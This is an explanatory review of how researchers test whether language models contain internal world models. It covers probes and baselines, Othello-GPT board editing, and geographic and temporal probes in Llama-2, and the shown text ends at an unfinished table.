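# Evidence standards for claims that language models have internal world models

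## What it means to say a language model has a world model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and estimates what comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its weights each time its estimate is off. Researchers disagree about what the network learns this way. Some think it learns surface statistics, correlations between words that are enough to make its output look informed. Others think it learns to model the process that produced the text, and so contains a representation of the situation the words describe. Researchers usually call such a representation a *world model*.

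The difference matters in practice because correlations that hold in the training text may fail elsewhere, as Li, Hopkins and colleagues noted in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They studied the question in Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on move records from a board game. In *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) still describe an impasse between "genuine understanding" and "pattern matching". Part of the problem is that the notion of a world model is vague. Millière and Buckner (2024), in the first part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, define it as an internal representation that lets a language model process text in ways consistent with real-world knowledge and dynamics. They add that no standard test for one exists, partly because of this vagueness and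 partly because few experiments can rule out shallow heuristics.

### Looking inside a network

A language model works on *tokens*, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. In ordinary text, a token is a word or part of a word. In Othello-GPT, it is the square where a player put a disc. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of *layers*. Each layer updates a token's list using the numbers in that list and in the lists of earlier tokens. The numbers the layers produce are called *activations*. The network converts the last layer's activations into a probability for every possible next token.

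To test whether the activations carry some fact, such as whether a review is favourable, a researcher collects activations for many reviews with known answers, trains a *probe* (a separate small model) to predict the answer from the activations, and checks it on reviews held back from its training. If the probe succeeds, the fact is *decodable*. A *linear probe* only takes weighted sums of the activations, so it can do little computing of its own. A *nonlinear probe* is a small neural network and may compute things that the studied network never did.

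A language model may not use the information that can be decoded from its activations. Millière and Buckner, in the second part of their introduction, imagine someone throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, an observer might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. They cite three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, of which a probe on its own tests only the first: the activations must carry information about a feature, they must influence behaviour in a way that bears on the task, and it must be possible for them to misrepresent the feature.

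Probe scores also need a *baseline*, because almost any processing preserves some information about the input. When Li, Hopkins and colleagues probed a copy of their network with random weights, the probes still beat a constant guess, so the informative figure was the gap between probe scores on the trained and untrained networks. Another common baseline is *static word vectors*, which represent each word as one fixed list of numbers based on which words it occurs with.

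To test whether a network uses the information a probe finds, researchers perform *interventions*, in which they change activations partway through a computation and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. For example, they can record a network's activations on a prompt about the capital of France, then run the network on a prompt about the capital of Germany and replace one component's activations with those recorded from the France prompt. If the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, that component carries information the network relies on.

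### Two camps and a survey

Much of the early argument went on without such tools. Mitchell and Krakauer's 2022 essay *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, published in PNAS in 2023, describes two camps. One holds that large language models truly understand language and can reason in a general way, though not yet at a human level. Its evidence is mostly performance, including scores on language tests where Google's PaLM often matched or beat people. The other replies that text teaches a network the form of language but not its meaning, because the network has no experience or mental model of the world. For example, it can use the word "tickle" but has never felt one. On this view, people who see understanding in fluent text are repeating the mistake of those who saw it in Eliza, a simple chatbot of the 1960s.

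To show how divided researchers are, the essay cites a poll of natural-language-processing researchers from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022). One question was whether a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power. Of 480 respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

Mitchell and Krakauer's main worry about the performance evidence is that models may score well by using shortcuts. In one test, the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, the system is given an argument and chooses which of two statements fits it. One argument says that felons should be allowed to vote and that someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The choice is between the statements that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. BERT, an early language model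 from Google, scored nearly as well as humans. Other researchers noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the right choice. When they altered the test so that these cues no longer worked, BERT did roughly as well as random guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that many subtler shortcuts remain undetected, and that any test built for humans may contain some that a large enough network can exploit.

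They are less certain than either camp. They argue that human understanding rests on concepts, which are compressed causal models that let people generalize from little data and reason about what would have happened otherwise. They judged that the systems of 2022 lacked these abilities apart from "limited sparks". But they leave open whether networks might build such concepts, or whether correlations on a vast scale could amount to a nonhuman form of understanding, and they call for new probing methods to find out.

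The essay does not mention Othello-GPT, though it is sometimes easy to mistake for a response because the two preprints appeared in the same month, October 2022. It cites an earlier probing study by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas among the "promising initial efforts", so if anything it calls for more work of the kind the Othello-GPT team was doing.

### Representing, simulating, understanding

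People often conflate three claims about a network: that it represents a state of affairs, that it can simulate how that state would change, and that it understands that state. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) quotes the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who in 2023 called Othello-GPT "a compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models" and believed that LLMs understand the world to some extent.

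*LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a scale of models, devised by Andreas, that illustrates the difference between representing a system and simulating it. The lowest level is a lookup table of memorized answers. A map of the solar system ranks higher. It shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where Mercury will be relative to Earth tomorrow. Showing that requires moving parts, such as those of an orrery, a mechanical model of the planets. An orrery can't show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier, which requires a simulator that includes gravity.

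Researchers disagree about how far up this scale a system must be to count as a world model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, would reserve the term for systems that represent a state, model how it changes over time and generate testable predictions, so a map would not qualify. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) accepts that language models can internalize game states and coordinates, but describes them as "often reactive rather than truly predictive".

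Gupta and Pruthi argue that even simulating a system falls short of understanding it. Their clearest example is Douglas Hofstadter's thought experiment about a computer made of spring-loaded dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. When it runs on 641, one particular domino never falls. A perfect simulation would trace this to the neighbouring dominoes, which never fall either, and so on back to the start. A person would want the explanation that 641 is prime, which no domino's position shows. Similarly, a reader can check that every step of a proof is valid without seeing why the steps come in that order. A student can also picture electrons jumping between fixed orbits in Niels Bohr's model of the atom and still miss the point of the theory, which was to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies.

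One reply is to add "641 is prime" to the states that the world model tracks. Gupta and Pruthi answer that this makes the idea impossible to refute, because any missing piece of understanding can become one more state. Their objection is fair against a general theory of understanding, but weaker against a claim about one network, because a researcher can probe that network for primality and may fail to find it. Gupta and Pruthi dispute the inference from a world model to understanding, but they don't deny that AI systems can understand.

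### Criteria for a world model

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), who also co-wrote the Othello-GPT paper, offer testable conditions for representation and set understanding aside. Their definition leaves out simulating the results of actions, which they defer to future work, and it does not treat accuracy as proof. A program could predict every tic-tac-toe board perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, yet it seems unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. People usually want to know whether good performance will carry over to new situations, and that depends on how the system gets its answers.

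Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use the sentiment neuron as their running example. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. One unit tracked whether the text was favourable. A simple threshold on that unit sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

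| Symbol | Meaning | Sentiment neuron |
|---|---|---|
| $W$ | the world | reviewers and their feelings |
| $X$ | the input | the text of the review |
| $Z$ | activations partway through | the values of the units |
| $Y$ | the output | the next character |
| $M$ | a simplified state of the world | the writer's sentiment |
| $g: Z \to M$ | a simple map | reading off one unit |

An observation process $\alpha: W \to X$ turns the world into input; here, people write reviews. The network computes $f_1: X \to Z$ and then $f_2: Z \to Y$. A modelling function $\varphi_1: W \to M$ goes straight from the world to the simplified state, as when a human labels a reviewer's mood. The activations contain a world model if both routes give the same answer:

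$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

Both $g$ and $\varphi_1$ must come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. Without that limit, the definition would be trivial, since one could pick any $g$ and define $\varphi_1$ as whatever comes out.

A world model is *learned* if no map $h: X \to M$ as simple as $g$ satisfies $h = g \circ f_1$. For the sentiment neuron, $g$ reads a single unit, so the comparable map would read a single character, which can't reveal a review's sentiment. The result looks less impressive if $h$ is allowed to be more complex. Radford and colleagues list an accuracy of 91.87% on the same film reviews for an older method, essentially a weighted sum over words and short phrases. The network had to start from raw characters, but it may have learned little more than which words satisfied customers use.

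This condition is harder to meet than it looks. Statistics about which words occur together already contain rough linear models of gender, of countries and their capitals, and of geography. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore say that more work is needed to show that the map of places Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark extracted from Llama-2, a language model from Meta, was learned. They also give an example from mathematics. If a system's state consists of $n$ numbers and only one number measured from it is recorded over time, then under mild conditions, by a theorem of Floris Takens, any window of $2n+1$ successive readings contains a smoothly distorted copy of the whole system. A network that seems to have reconstructed the hidden dynamics may therefore only have kept what was already in its input. When $X$ and $Z$ differ greatly in size, "equally simple" is hard to judge, so they suggest replacing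 $f_1$ with a random function and probing that, much like the untrained-network baseline.

A world model is *emergent* if no equally simple map recovers it from the output, so that no simple $h: Y \to M$ satisfies $h \circ f_2 = g$. Radford and colleagues found a unit for sentiment in a network trained to predict the next character of reviews. The unit is emergent because sentiment cannot be read off the next character. It would have been no surprise in a network trained to label reviews as positive or negative. "Emergent" here does not refer to abilities that appear suddenly during training.

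A state can meet both conditions and still do nothing. If the activations consist of two parts, and the state sits in one while the later layers read only the other, a probe will find it every time and the output will never depend on it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model *causally complete* if $M$ alone determines the output, meaning that some $\varphi_2: M \to Y$ gives $\varphi_2 \circ g = f_2$. They doubt that anyone will find a complete one inside ChatGPT, though it may be possible for synthetic tasks such as clock arithmetic. A *causal* world model need only determine some aspect $A$ of the output. With $h: Y \to A$ picking out that aspect, and $\varphi_2$ now running from $M$ to $A$, the condition is

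$$h \circ f_2 = \varphi_2 \circ g$$

where the aspect has to vary from one input to another. On ordinary inputs this equation could hold through mere correlation, so it makes sense to test it on edited activations as well. Radford and colleagues did this when they fixed the sentiment unit at 1 or −1 while the network wrote reviews. The reviews came out favourable or unfavourable to match, although the negative ones sometimes contained positive sentences. The unit is therefore causal for the mood of the text, but not complete, because mood does not settle the next letter.

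Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, found that removing the sentiment neuron barely hurt a sentiment classifier, and that 100 randomly chosen neurons worked better for the classifier than that neuron did. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg consider these results unclear and irrelevant to their argument. The results do suggest that information about sentiment is spread across the network, so a unit that can steer the output may not be the only place where the state is stored.

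Finally, a world model is *local* if the conditions hold only for some part $W'$ of the world. The sentiment neuron may well be local to reviews, since its network was trained only on reviews. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a study by Belinda Li, Nye and Andreas, who fine-tuned a language model on stories about beakers of coloured liquid. When the researchers spliced together activations from two stories, each with a different beaker emptied, the model's continuations were more often consistent with both beakers being empty. The experiment did not show that the model uses the same representation for other kinds of text. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg speculate that local models are the most one can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

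Real networks satisfy all these equations only approximately, and how accurate the approximation must be depends on the case. The beaker study relied on probes that did much better than chance but were far from perfect. Such results are consistent with a network that uses a world model for part of its work and a *bag of heuristics*, a large collection of narrow rules, for the rest. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think many networks, including Othello-GPT, may work this way.

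## Othello-GPT: reading and editing a board inside a small network

Othello is a two-player game on an 8×8 board. It starts with two black and two white discs in the centre, and Black moves first. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in an unbroken straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change to the player's colour. When neither player can move, the one with more discs wins. A move can change discs on the far side of the board, so a list of moves shows directly which squares are occupied but not the colour of the disc on each.

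The world here is an Othello board of 64 squares, each black, white or empty, and a short program can compute its state from the moves. Li and colleagues generated 20 million games of random legal moves and trained an eight-layer network to predict the next move. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre four. Each token started as a random list of numbers, so nothing in the input indicated that there was a board or that C4 is next to B4.

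On games held back from training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for a network with random weights. To check whether the network had memorized games, the team trained another copy on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the tree of possible games. The new copy's error rate was still only 0.02% on sequences it had never received. Memorized sequences can't explain that result, but the test doesn't rule out other explanations, such as rules of thumb about which squares are usually legal, which would also carry over to new openings.

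### Reading the board

Li and colleagues next trained probes to label each square black, white or empty from the activations at a given layer. Linear probes had an error of at least 20% at every layer, only slightly better than their 27% to 29% on the untrained network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer had an error of 1.7% at the seventh layer, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

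A probe that powerful may be computing the board position itself. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, gives this as the reason she was unimpressed at first, when prominent researchers such as Chris Olah of Anthropic were enthusiastic. If the activations contained only a compressed list of the moves, a strong enough nonlinear probe trained on the correct boards could learn to work out the position from that list, even though Othello-GPT had no representation of the board.

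Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained probes on ELMo, an earlier language model, to identify each word's part of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. Random labels reflect nothing about language, so a probe can only succeed by memorizing them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, while a nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two did almost equally well on parts of speech, but the nonlinear probe was much better at memorizing, so it could have reached its score while relying much less on information from ELMo.

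The untrained network serves a similar purpose in the Othello study. If a nonlinear probe could compute the board from any scrambled record of the moves, it should have done well on the untrained network too, but it did not. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because training might produce a tidier record of the moves, from which a probe could compute the board more easily.

### Mine and yours

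The linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same trained network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The linear probes' accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

If a black disc isn't flipped for several turns, its colour stays the same, but its label relative to the player to move alternates between "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's. Let $r$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when $r = t$ and white when $r \neq t$.

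| To move | Disc is | $t$ | $r$ | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | 1 | 1 | black |
| White | yours | −1 | −1 | black |
| Black | yours | 1 | −1 | white |
| White | mine | −1 | 1 | white |

This pattern is called an exclusive-or. A linear probe on $r$ and $t$ computes a score $ar + bt + c$ and outputs "black" when the score is positive. The scores for the two black rows are $a + b + c$ and $-a - b + c$. Both must be positive, so their sum, $2c$, must be positive. The scores for the two white rows also add up to $2c$, but here the sum must be negative, so no choice of weights can satisfy both conditions.

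A nonlinear probe can get round this with two hidden units, which can compute $|r + t|$. This value is 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. The suspicion about strong probes was therefore partly right, because the nonlinear probe was probably computing something the network had not, though it may have been only this one small step. The linear probe's 75% accuracy also makes sense. About half the squares are empty on average, so a probe would score about that if it recognized all the empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest.

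The relative labels suit the task because the network predicts moves for both players and the rules are the same for each. Attention heads are the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, and Nanda and colleagues also found some that attended only to one player's moves and switched sides every turn. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, could read the relative labels with a linear probe even from a one-layer network. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, also read these labels with linear probes, in networks trained on variants of the rules.

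We need a baseline to judge how much of the 99.6% reflects what the network learned. Nanda and colleagues list about 35% for an untrained network, but that is too low to be much use, since a probe that always answered "empty" would beat it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, offers a better baseline, which predicts the board from who last placed a disc on each square and when, as if discs never flipped. It scored 80% for colours and 81% for relative labels. In Garg's tests, the linear colour probe scored only 74%, so it is no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. The linear probe for relative labels scored 99%, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Garg notes that a baseline using rough rules to approximate flips would score higher, which would leave a smaller gap.

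This result changed Mitchell's mind because a linear probe is too weak to play out a game from a list of moves. She was even more impressed after she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove the finding.

The episode also shows that a failed probe proves little. Li and colleagues had concluded that the representation was nonlinear "in an essential way", but their linear probes had shown only that one set of labels, the one natural to a person looking at a board, could not be read linearly. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". Nobody can try every way of labelling a state, so a negative result is evidence against a particular encoding and much weaker evidence that the information is absent.

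Successful probes can also miss part of a representation's structure. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) reconstructs the separate linear probes from a more compact scheme, with one set of vectors for squares, another for disc labels and a matrix that combines them. The paper suggests that the linear directions may be projections of this richer structure.

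### Editing the board

None of this shows that the network uses the board to choose moves. Kenneth Li, first author of the original study, explains the missing step with a parable in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023). A crow outside a window hears two people call out their Othello moves and starts calling legal moves of its own. The players find birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like their board. One rearranges the seeds, and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

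To do the equivalent in Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues took a partial game and chose one square to change, for example from white to black. They ran the network to a middle layer and adjusted the activations at the latest move, in small steps, until the nonlinear probe reported the altered board. Each step followed the rule

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}$$

where $x$ is the list of activations, $L$ measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The probe itself stayed fixed. They then ran the next layer, which partly undid the change because it also drew on unedited activations from earlier moves. So they edited again, and repeated this up to the last layer.

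The error score is the number of illegal moves among the network's top N predictions plus the number of legal moves missing from them, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board. Each wrong prediction therefore counts as two errors. Without editing, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the altered board. With editing, the average was 0.12, and because errors come in twos, at least 94% of cases had none.

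Li and colleagues ran a second set of 1,000 cases in which the altered board could not arise in legal play. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is harder to explain away than the first, because the network could not have learned in training which moves usually follow such a board.

Still, adjusting hundreds of numbers until a probe gives the desired answer could disturb more than the board. Nanda and colleagues replaced the procedure with one addition per layer:

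$$x' = x + \alpha p_d$$

Here $p_d$ is their linear probe's direction for a given label on a given square. To flip an opponent's disc on F5, they added the "mine" direction for that square. They could also remove a disc by adding the "empty" direction.

| Edit | Errors per case without editing | With editing |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
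| Nanda and colleagues, changing a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The researchers trained these probes only on board positions, not on which moves were legal. When they changed the board that the probes had found inside the network, its predictions changed to the moves that the rules allow on the new board. The network therefore uses this board, which meets the formal criteria for being causal for which moves the network treats as legal. Li and colleagues also edited occupied squares one at a time to find which ones each prediction depended on. In almost every case, these were the squares that made the move legal.

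### Moves before the board

If the network always worked out the board and then derived the moves from it, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this by finding the first layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly and the first layer at which the network's top predictions were exactly the legal moves. From about move 30, the correct moves sometimes appeared first, and this became more common as the game went on. The pattern persisted when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares needed to make each move legal, which suggests that it doesn't arise just because the network needs only part of the board by then.

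Late in the game, most of the few empty squares are likely to be legal moves, so the network may use a shortcut, such as checking whether an empty square has the opponent's discs around it. Yet editing the network's internal board still worked after move 30, where it cut the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that several mechanisms operate side by side, or that early layers make a rough prediction which later layers refine using the board. In either case, the board is only part of how the network predicts moves, and the network may also use a bag of heuristics.

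The probes also become less accurate towards the end of the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. Its top prediction can still be legal nearly every time, and the 0.01% error rate measures only that prediction. It is unclear whether the network uses shortcuts because its board representation gets worse, or whether the representation gets worse because shortcuts are enough.

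### Seven more models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, Llama-2 and Mistral. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time. Error rates rose to roughly 3% to 6% when the models had to predict two moves in a row. Models pretrained on ordinary text often did worse than models trained from scratch.

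Yuan and Søgaard describe their results as considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies, citing up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding". They compared the models with one another, though the phrase suggests that they matched the models' activations to the board without using labels. They took the final-layer activations of two models and learned a linear map from one set to the other, without using information about which activations belonged to the same position. They then measured how closely the results lined up using cosine similarity, which is 100% when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Their unsupervised scores for pairs of models range from about 73% to 97%.

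A high score means that two models organize their activations in similar ways, which could happen because both track the board or because both keep a similar record of the moves. The comparison also used models trained on only 20,000 games. On the random games, models trained on that little data made illegal predictions 24% to 38% of the time, so it is doubtful that they tracked the board accurately. Yuan and Søgaard show that a wider range of models can learn to predict legal moves, but the probes and edits in the earlier studies remain much stronger evidence of a board inside the network.

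### From one game to language

Andrew Ng praised Othello-GPT in his letter *Does AI Understand the World?* (2023), and wrote that he had "little doubt" that models trained on human text also build world models. As further evidence, he cited behaviour he found hard to explain otherwise. For example, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions in English can also follow them in other languages.

Othello-GPT shows that training a network to predict the next token can produce a representation of an unseen state that the network can use, contrary to some critics' claim that such training can never produce more than surface statistics. It does not show whether the same happens in a model trained on text, because Othello is an unusually favourable case. The moves determine the board completely, the board is all one needs to know to list the legal moves, and a computer can generate as many error-free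 games as the training requires. Text describes the world only in part, and often wrongly, and a general model must divide its capacity among countless subjects instead of using it all for one game.

Even within Othello, the result is weaker when the games come from people. Li and colleagues trained the same kind of network on games from a collection of about 140,000 played by experts. It made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time, and the error of the nonlinear probes never fell below 9.4%. The expert games were far fewer than the random ones and also followed strategy, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered. But human writing is more like the expert games than the random ones in that people produce it for their own purposes and it does not sample evenly from everything that could happen.

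Mitchell accepts that Othello-GPT has a causal representation of the board, but concludes that claims of abstract world models in general language models still lack strong evidence. Kenneth Li was also cautious about this. In Othello, he and his colleagues knew the full state of the board and could probe every square. For a real language model, Li wrote, researchers know at best a small fraction of the world model it might contain. They can only test for the parts they already know how to describe.

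## Places and dates read from Llama-2

Researchers know how to describe locations and dates, and public records list them for many thousands of names. Gurnee and Tegmark used such records to look for a map and a timeline inside the Llama-2 models. They assembled three datasets of places, covering the world, the United States and New York City, and three of dated items: historical figures, with their years of death; songs, films and books, with their release dates; and New York Times headlines.

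Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through the network, recorded the activations at its last token, and trained linear probes to predict the coordinates or the date. The probes used ridge regression, which minimizes squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty makes a probe less likely to fit chance patterns in its training examples. They put all the buildings of one complex together in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise a probe could locate one university building by having trained on its neighbour.

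They scored the probes with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y$ is the true value, $\hat{y}$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average of the true values. Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Anything worse than that is negative.

For the largest Llama-2 model, with 70 billion weights, $R^2$ was 0.911 for places around the world and 0.835 for the death dates of historical figures, but only 0.359 for places in New York City. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones, so this result, unlike the first Othello result, does not depend on a powerful probe. The New York list includes individual schools and bridges, and Gurnee and Tegmark warn that their data include many names the models haven't learned. The low New York score may therefore reflect a lack of facts about these places more than the lack of an internal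 map.

### Sorting by country

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised the possibility that a probe can get a high $R^2$ without any map in the network. Suppose the activations record only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. Because the probe trains on true coordinates, it can learn each country's average latitude and assign it to that country's direction, so the information about where countries are would be in the probe rather than the network.

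A probe that uses only a city's country can still predict its location well. For example, given two French and two Egyptian cities, it assigns each city its country's average location.

| City | True latitude | Prediction | Error | Difference from average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lille | 50.6° | 46.95° | 3.65° | 13.3° |
| Marseille | 43.3° | 46.95° | −3.65° | 6.0° |
| Alexandria | 31.2° | 27.65° | 3.55° | −6.1° |
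| Aswan | 24.1° | 27.65° | −3.55° | −13.2° |

The squared errors add up to 51.85 and the squared differences from the average to 424.34, so

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{51.85}{424.34} \approx 0.88$$

That is close to the scores for Llama-2, yet the probe can't tell that Lille is north of Marseille.

To separate the two explanations, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country out of the probe's training data and tested the probe on that country. They measured *proximity error*, the share of places whose predicted positions fall closer to a target's true location than the target's own prediction does. Random guessing would give 0.5. The error averaged 0.071 when the probe had trained on other places in the same country and 0.164 when it had not. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others but in the wrong absolute position.

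If the network had only country labels, a probe should be unable to locate a country it wasn't trained on. But the network might also have labels for groups that cross borders, such as "Mediterranean" or "Spanish-speaking", and a probe could use those to locate the country roughly. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore call the result weak evidence.

### Single neurons and a change of wording

Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. They found some whose values tracked location or date across different kinds of names. Nobody had trained these neurons on coordinates, so the probe can't have created the pattern. However, a neuron that tracks latitude could be responding to climate or region.

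The first version of the paper, from October 2023, did not include experiments in which the researchers edited neurons. The version published in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, added them. In the smallest Llama-2 model, the researchers fixed one "time neuron" at different values while the model predicted the decade in which a famous song, a film and a book came out. Changing the value could change the prediction in all three cases.

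They also set two space neurons and two time neurons to zero, one at a time, and listed the ten Wikipedia passages where each change hurt prediction most. For one space neuron, the passages were mainly climate codes and temperatures. For the other, the word to be predicted was often "Europe", as in a sentence about one of the oldest cities there. For the time neurons, many of the passages were titles of singles and albums.

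These edits show that a few neurons matter for a few kinds of prediction, but they test very little of the map. One would expect a network with region labels to have a neuron that helps predict "Europe", and none of the experiments moved a place to new coordinates to see whether the model's answers about it changed.

The wording also changed between the versions. The October 2023 abstract concluded that language models learn "literal world models". The ICLR abstract says they "possess basic ingredients of a world model", and the paper says it has not shown a dynamic causal one. The later wording fits the evidence better because the experiments don't test how a state changes.

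### Whether the map does any work

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, accepted the results in 2023 but not the conclusion. People mention Dallas and Austin in sentences about Texas, and Chicago and Milwaukee in sentences about the Great Lakes. Anything that records these habits will correlate with geography, and Marcus argued that such a correlation is no substitute for a map. His post also lists chatbot errors, including illegal chess moves, but those errors came from 2023 systems and have little bearing on the probe results.

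The probes put a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic Ocean. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Marcus quotes, suggested asking the model how far one of these cities is from a city that the probes place correctly. If the model works out distances from its internal map, it should give the wrong distance implied by the misplaced position. Davis was willing to bet at very long odds that it wouldn't.

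A question about distance is the right sort of test, but it may not settle whether the network contains a map. A regression pulls uncertain predictions towards the average of all places, which is east of the American cities. The probe may therefore be the reason some of the cities appear in the Atlantic, and if so, a correct answer about distance would not be evidence against a map in the network. A better test would be to change the city's position inside the network and then ask the question, much as the Othello researchers changed discs and checked the legal moves. However, Gurnee and Tegmark found in preliminary experiments that their models struggled with basic questions about spatial relations unless they could reason in several steps, which makes the effect of an edit harder to trace.

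In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) edited locations in two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, and tested the effect on predictions of a city's country, not on distances. They trained probes to read coordinates from the activations for city names, then adjusted the activations until the probe's reading moved towards the city's true position or away from it. Moving it closer improved the accuracy of a classifier that named the city's country from the last layer, and moving it away reduced that accuracy. The models' own next-word predictions, such as the country, changed in the same way.

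So the information the probes read affects the output, but it may do so as a country label. Pushing Lille's activations towards the correct coordinates probably makes them more like those of other French cities, which would make a model more likely to output "France" whether or not it has an internal map. A country label would be a much weaker explanation if moving Lille to Marseille's position changed the model's answer for Lille's distance from Paris.

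Davis also objected that the supposed map treats longitude as a line from −180° to 180°, even though the two ends meet. But the researchers chose to label longitude that way, and the probe learned to reproduce their labels. Chen and colleagues trained other probes with an error measured along the surface of a globe, so that the two ends counted as the same place. The resulting map separated China and Japan, which the ordinary map had mixed together. As with "mine" and "yours" in Othello, a representation can look odd because of how people label the state.

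### What word vectors already contain

Researchers had recovered geography from word statistics before 2023, and Marcus pointed to studies from 2009 and 2017 that did so with simpler techniques. Ruder, in *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, recalled the best-known example from static word vectors, in which subtracting France from Paris and adding Italy gives a vector near Rome. Ruder argued that studies of large models should draw baselines from this earlier work. Without a baseline, it is hard to know whether Llama-2's map was *learned* in the sense of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, or was already easy to read from the words.

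*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) supplied a baseline from static word vectors. Its March version trained ridge probes on two standard sets, GloVe and Word2Vec, using 100 large cities. GloVe gave an $R^2$ of 0.71 for latitude and 0.78 for longitude, and Word2Vec gave 0.66 and 0.87. For the birth years of 194 historical figures, $R^2$ was about 0.5, with an average error of about 350 years. The probes failed on elevation, population and income per head, so they could not extract arbitrary facts about a city.

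Those scores came close to Llama-2's, but each test used only about 20 held-out cities, all of them well known. A revised version, which cites work from late September 2026, uses the same names and training-test split as Gurnee and Tegmark. On this data, GloVe's scores fall to 0.47 and 0.53 for the two coordinates and 0.50 for year of death, while the smallest Llama-2 model scores 0.88 on both coordinates and 0.78 on year of death. Word vectors therefore explain about half the variation, which is a lot for such a simple method, but the gap with Llama-2 is much larger than the first version suggested.

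The probe can use similarities between place names and many ordinary words, none of which gives a coordinate. Names of places farther east are more similar to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", names farther west to "ucla" and "purdue", and names farther south to "dengue". In the March version, a score made from two words, similarity to "cold" minus similarity to "warm", had a correlation of 0.61 with latitude.

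Averaging word vectors doesn't distinguish places that share a name, so Barenholtz also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia entry its own fixed vector. The table compares it with GloVe, Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open model, on the names that have such a vector. Paired figures are for latitude and longitude.

| | $R^2$, places | Correlation within countries | Median error, places | $R^2$, year of death | Correlation within centuries | Median error, years |
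|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
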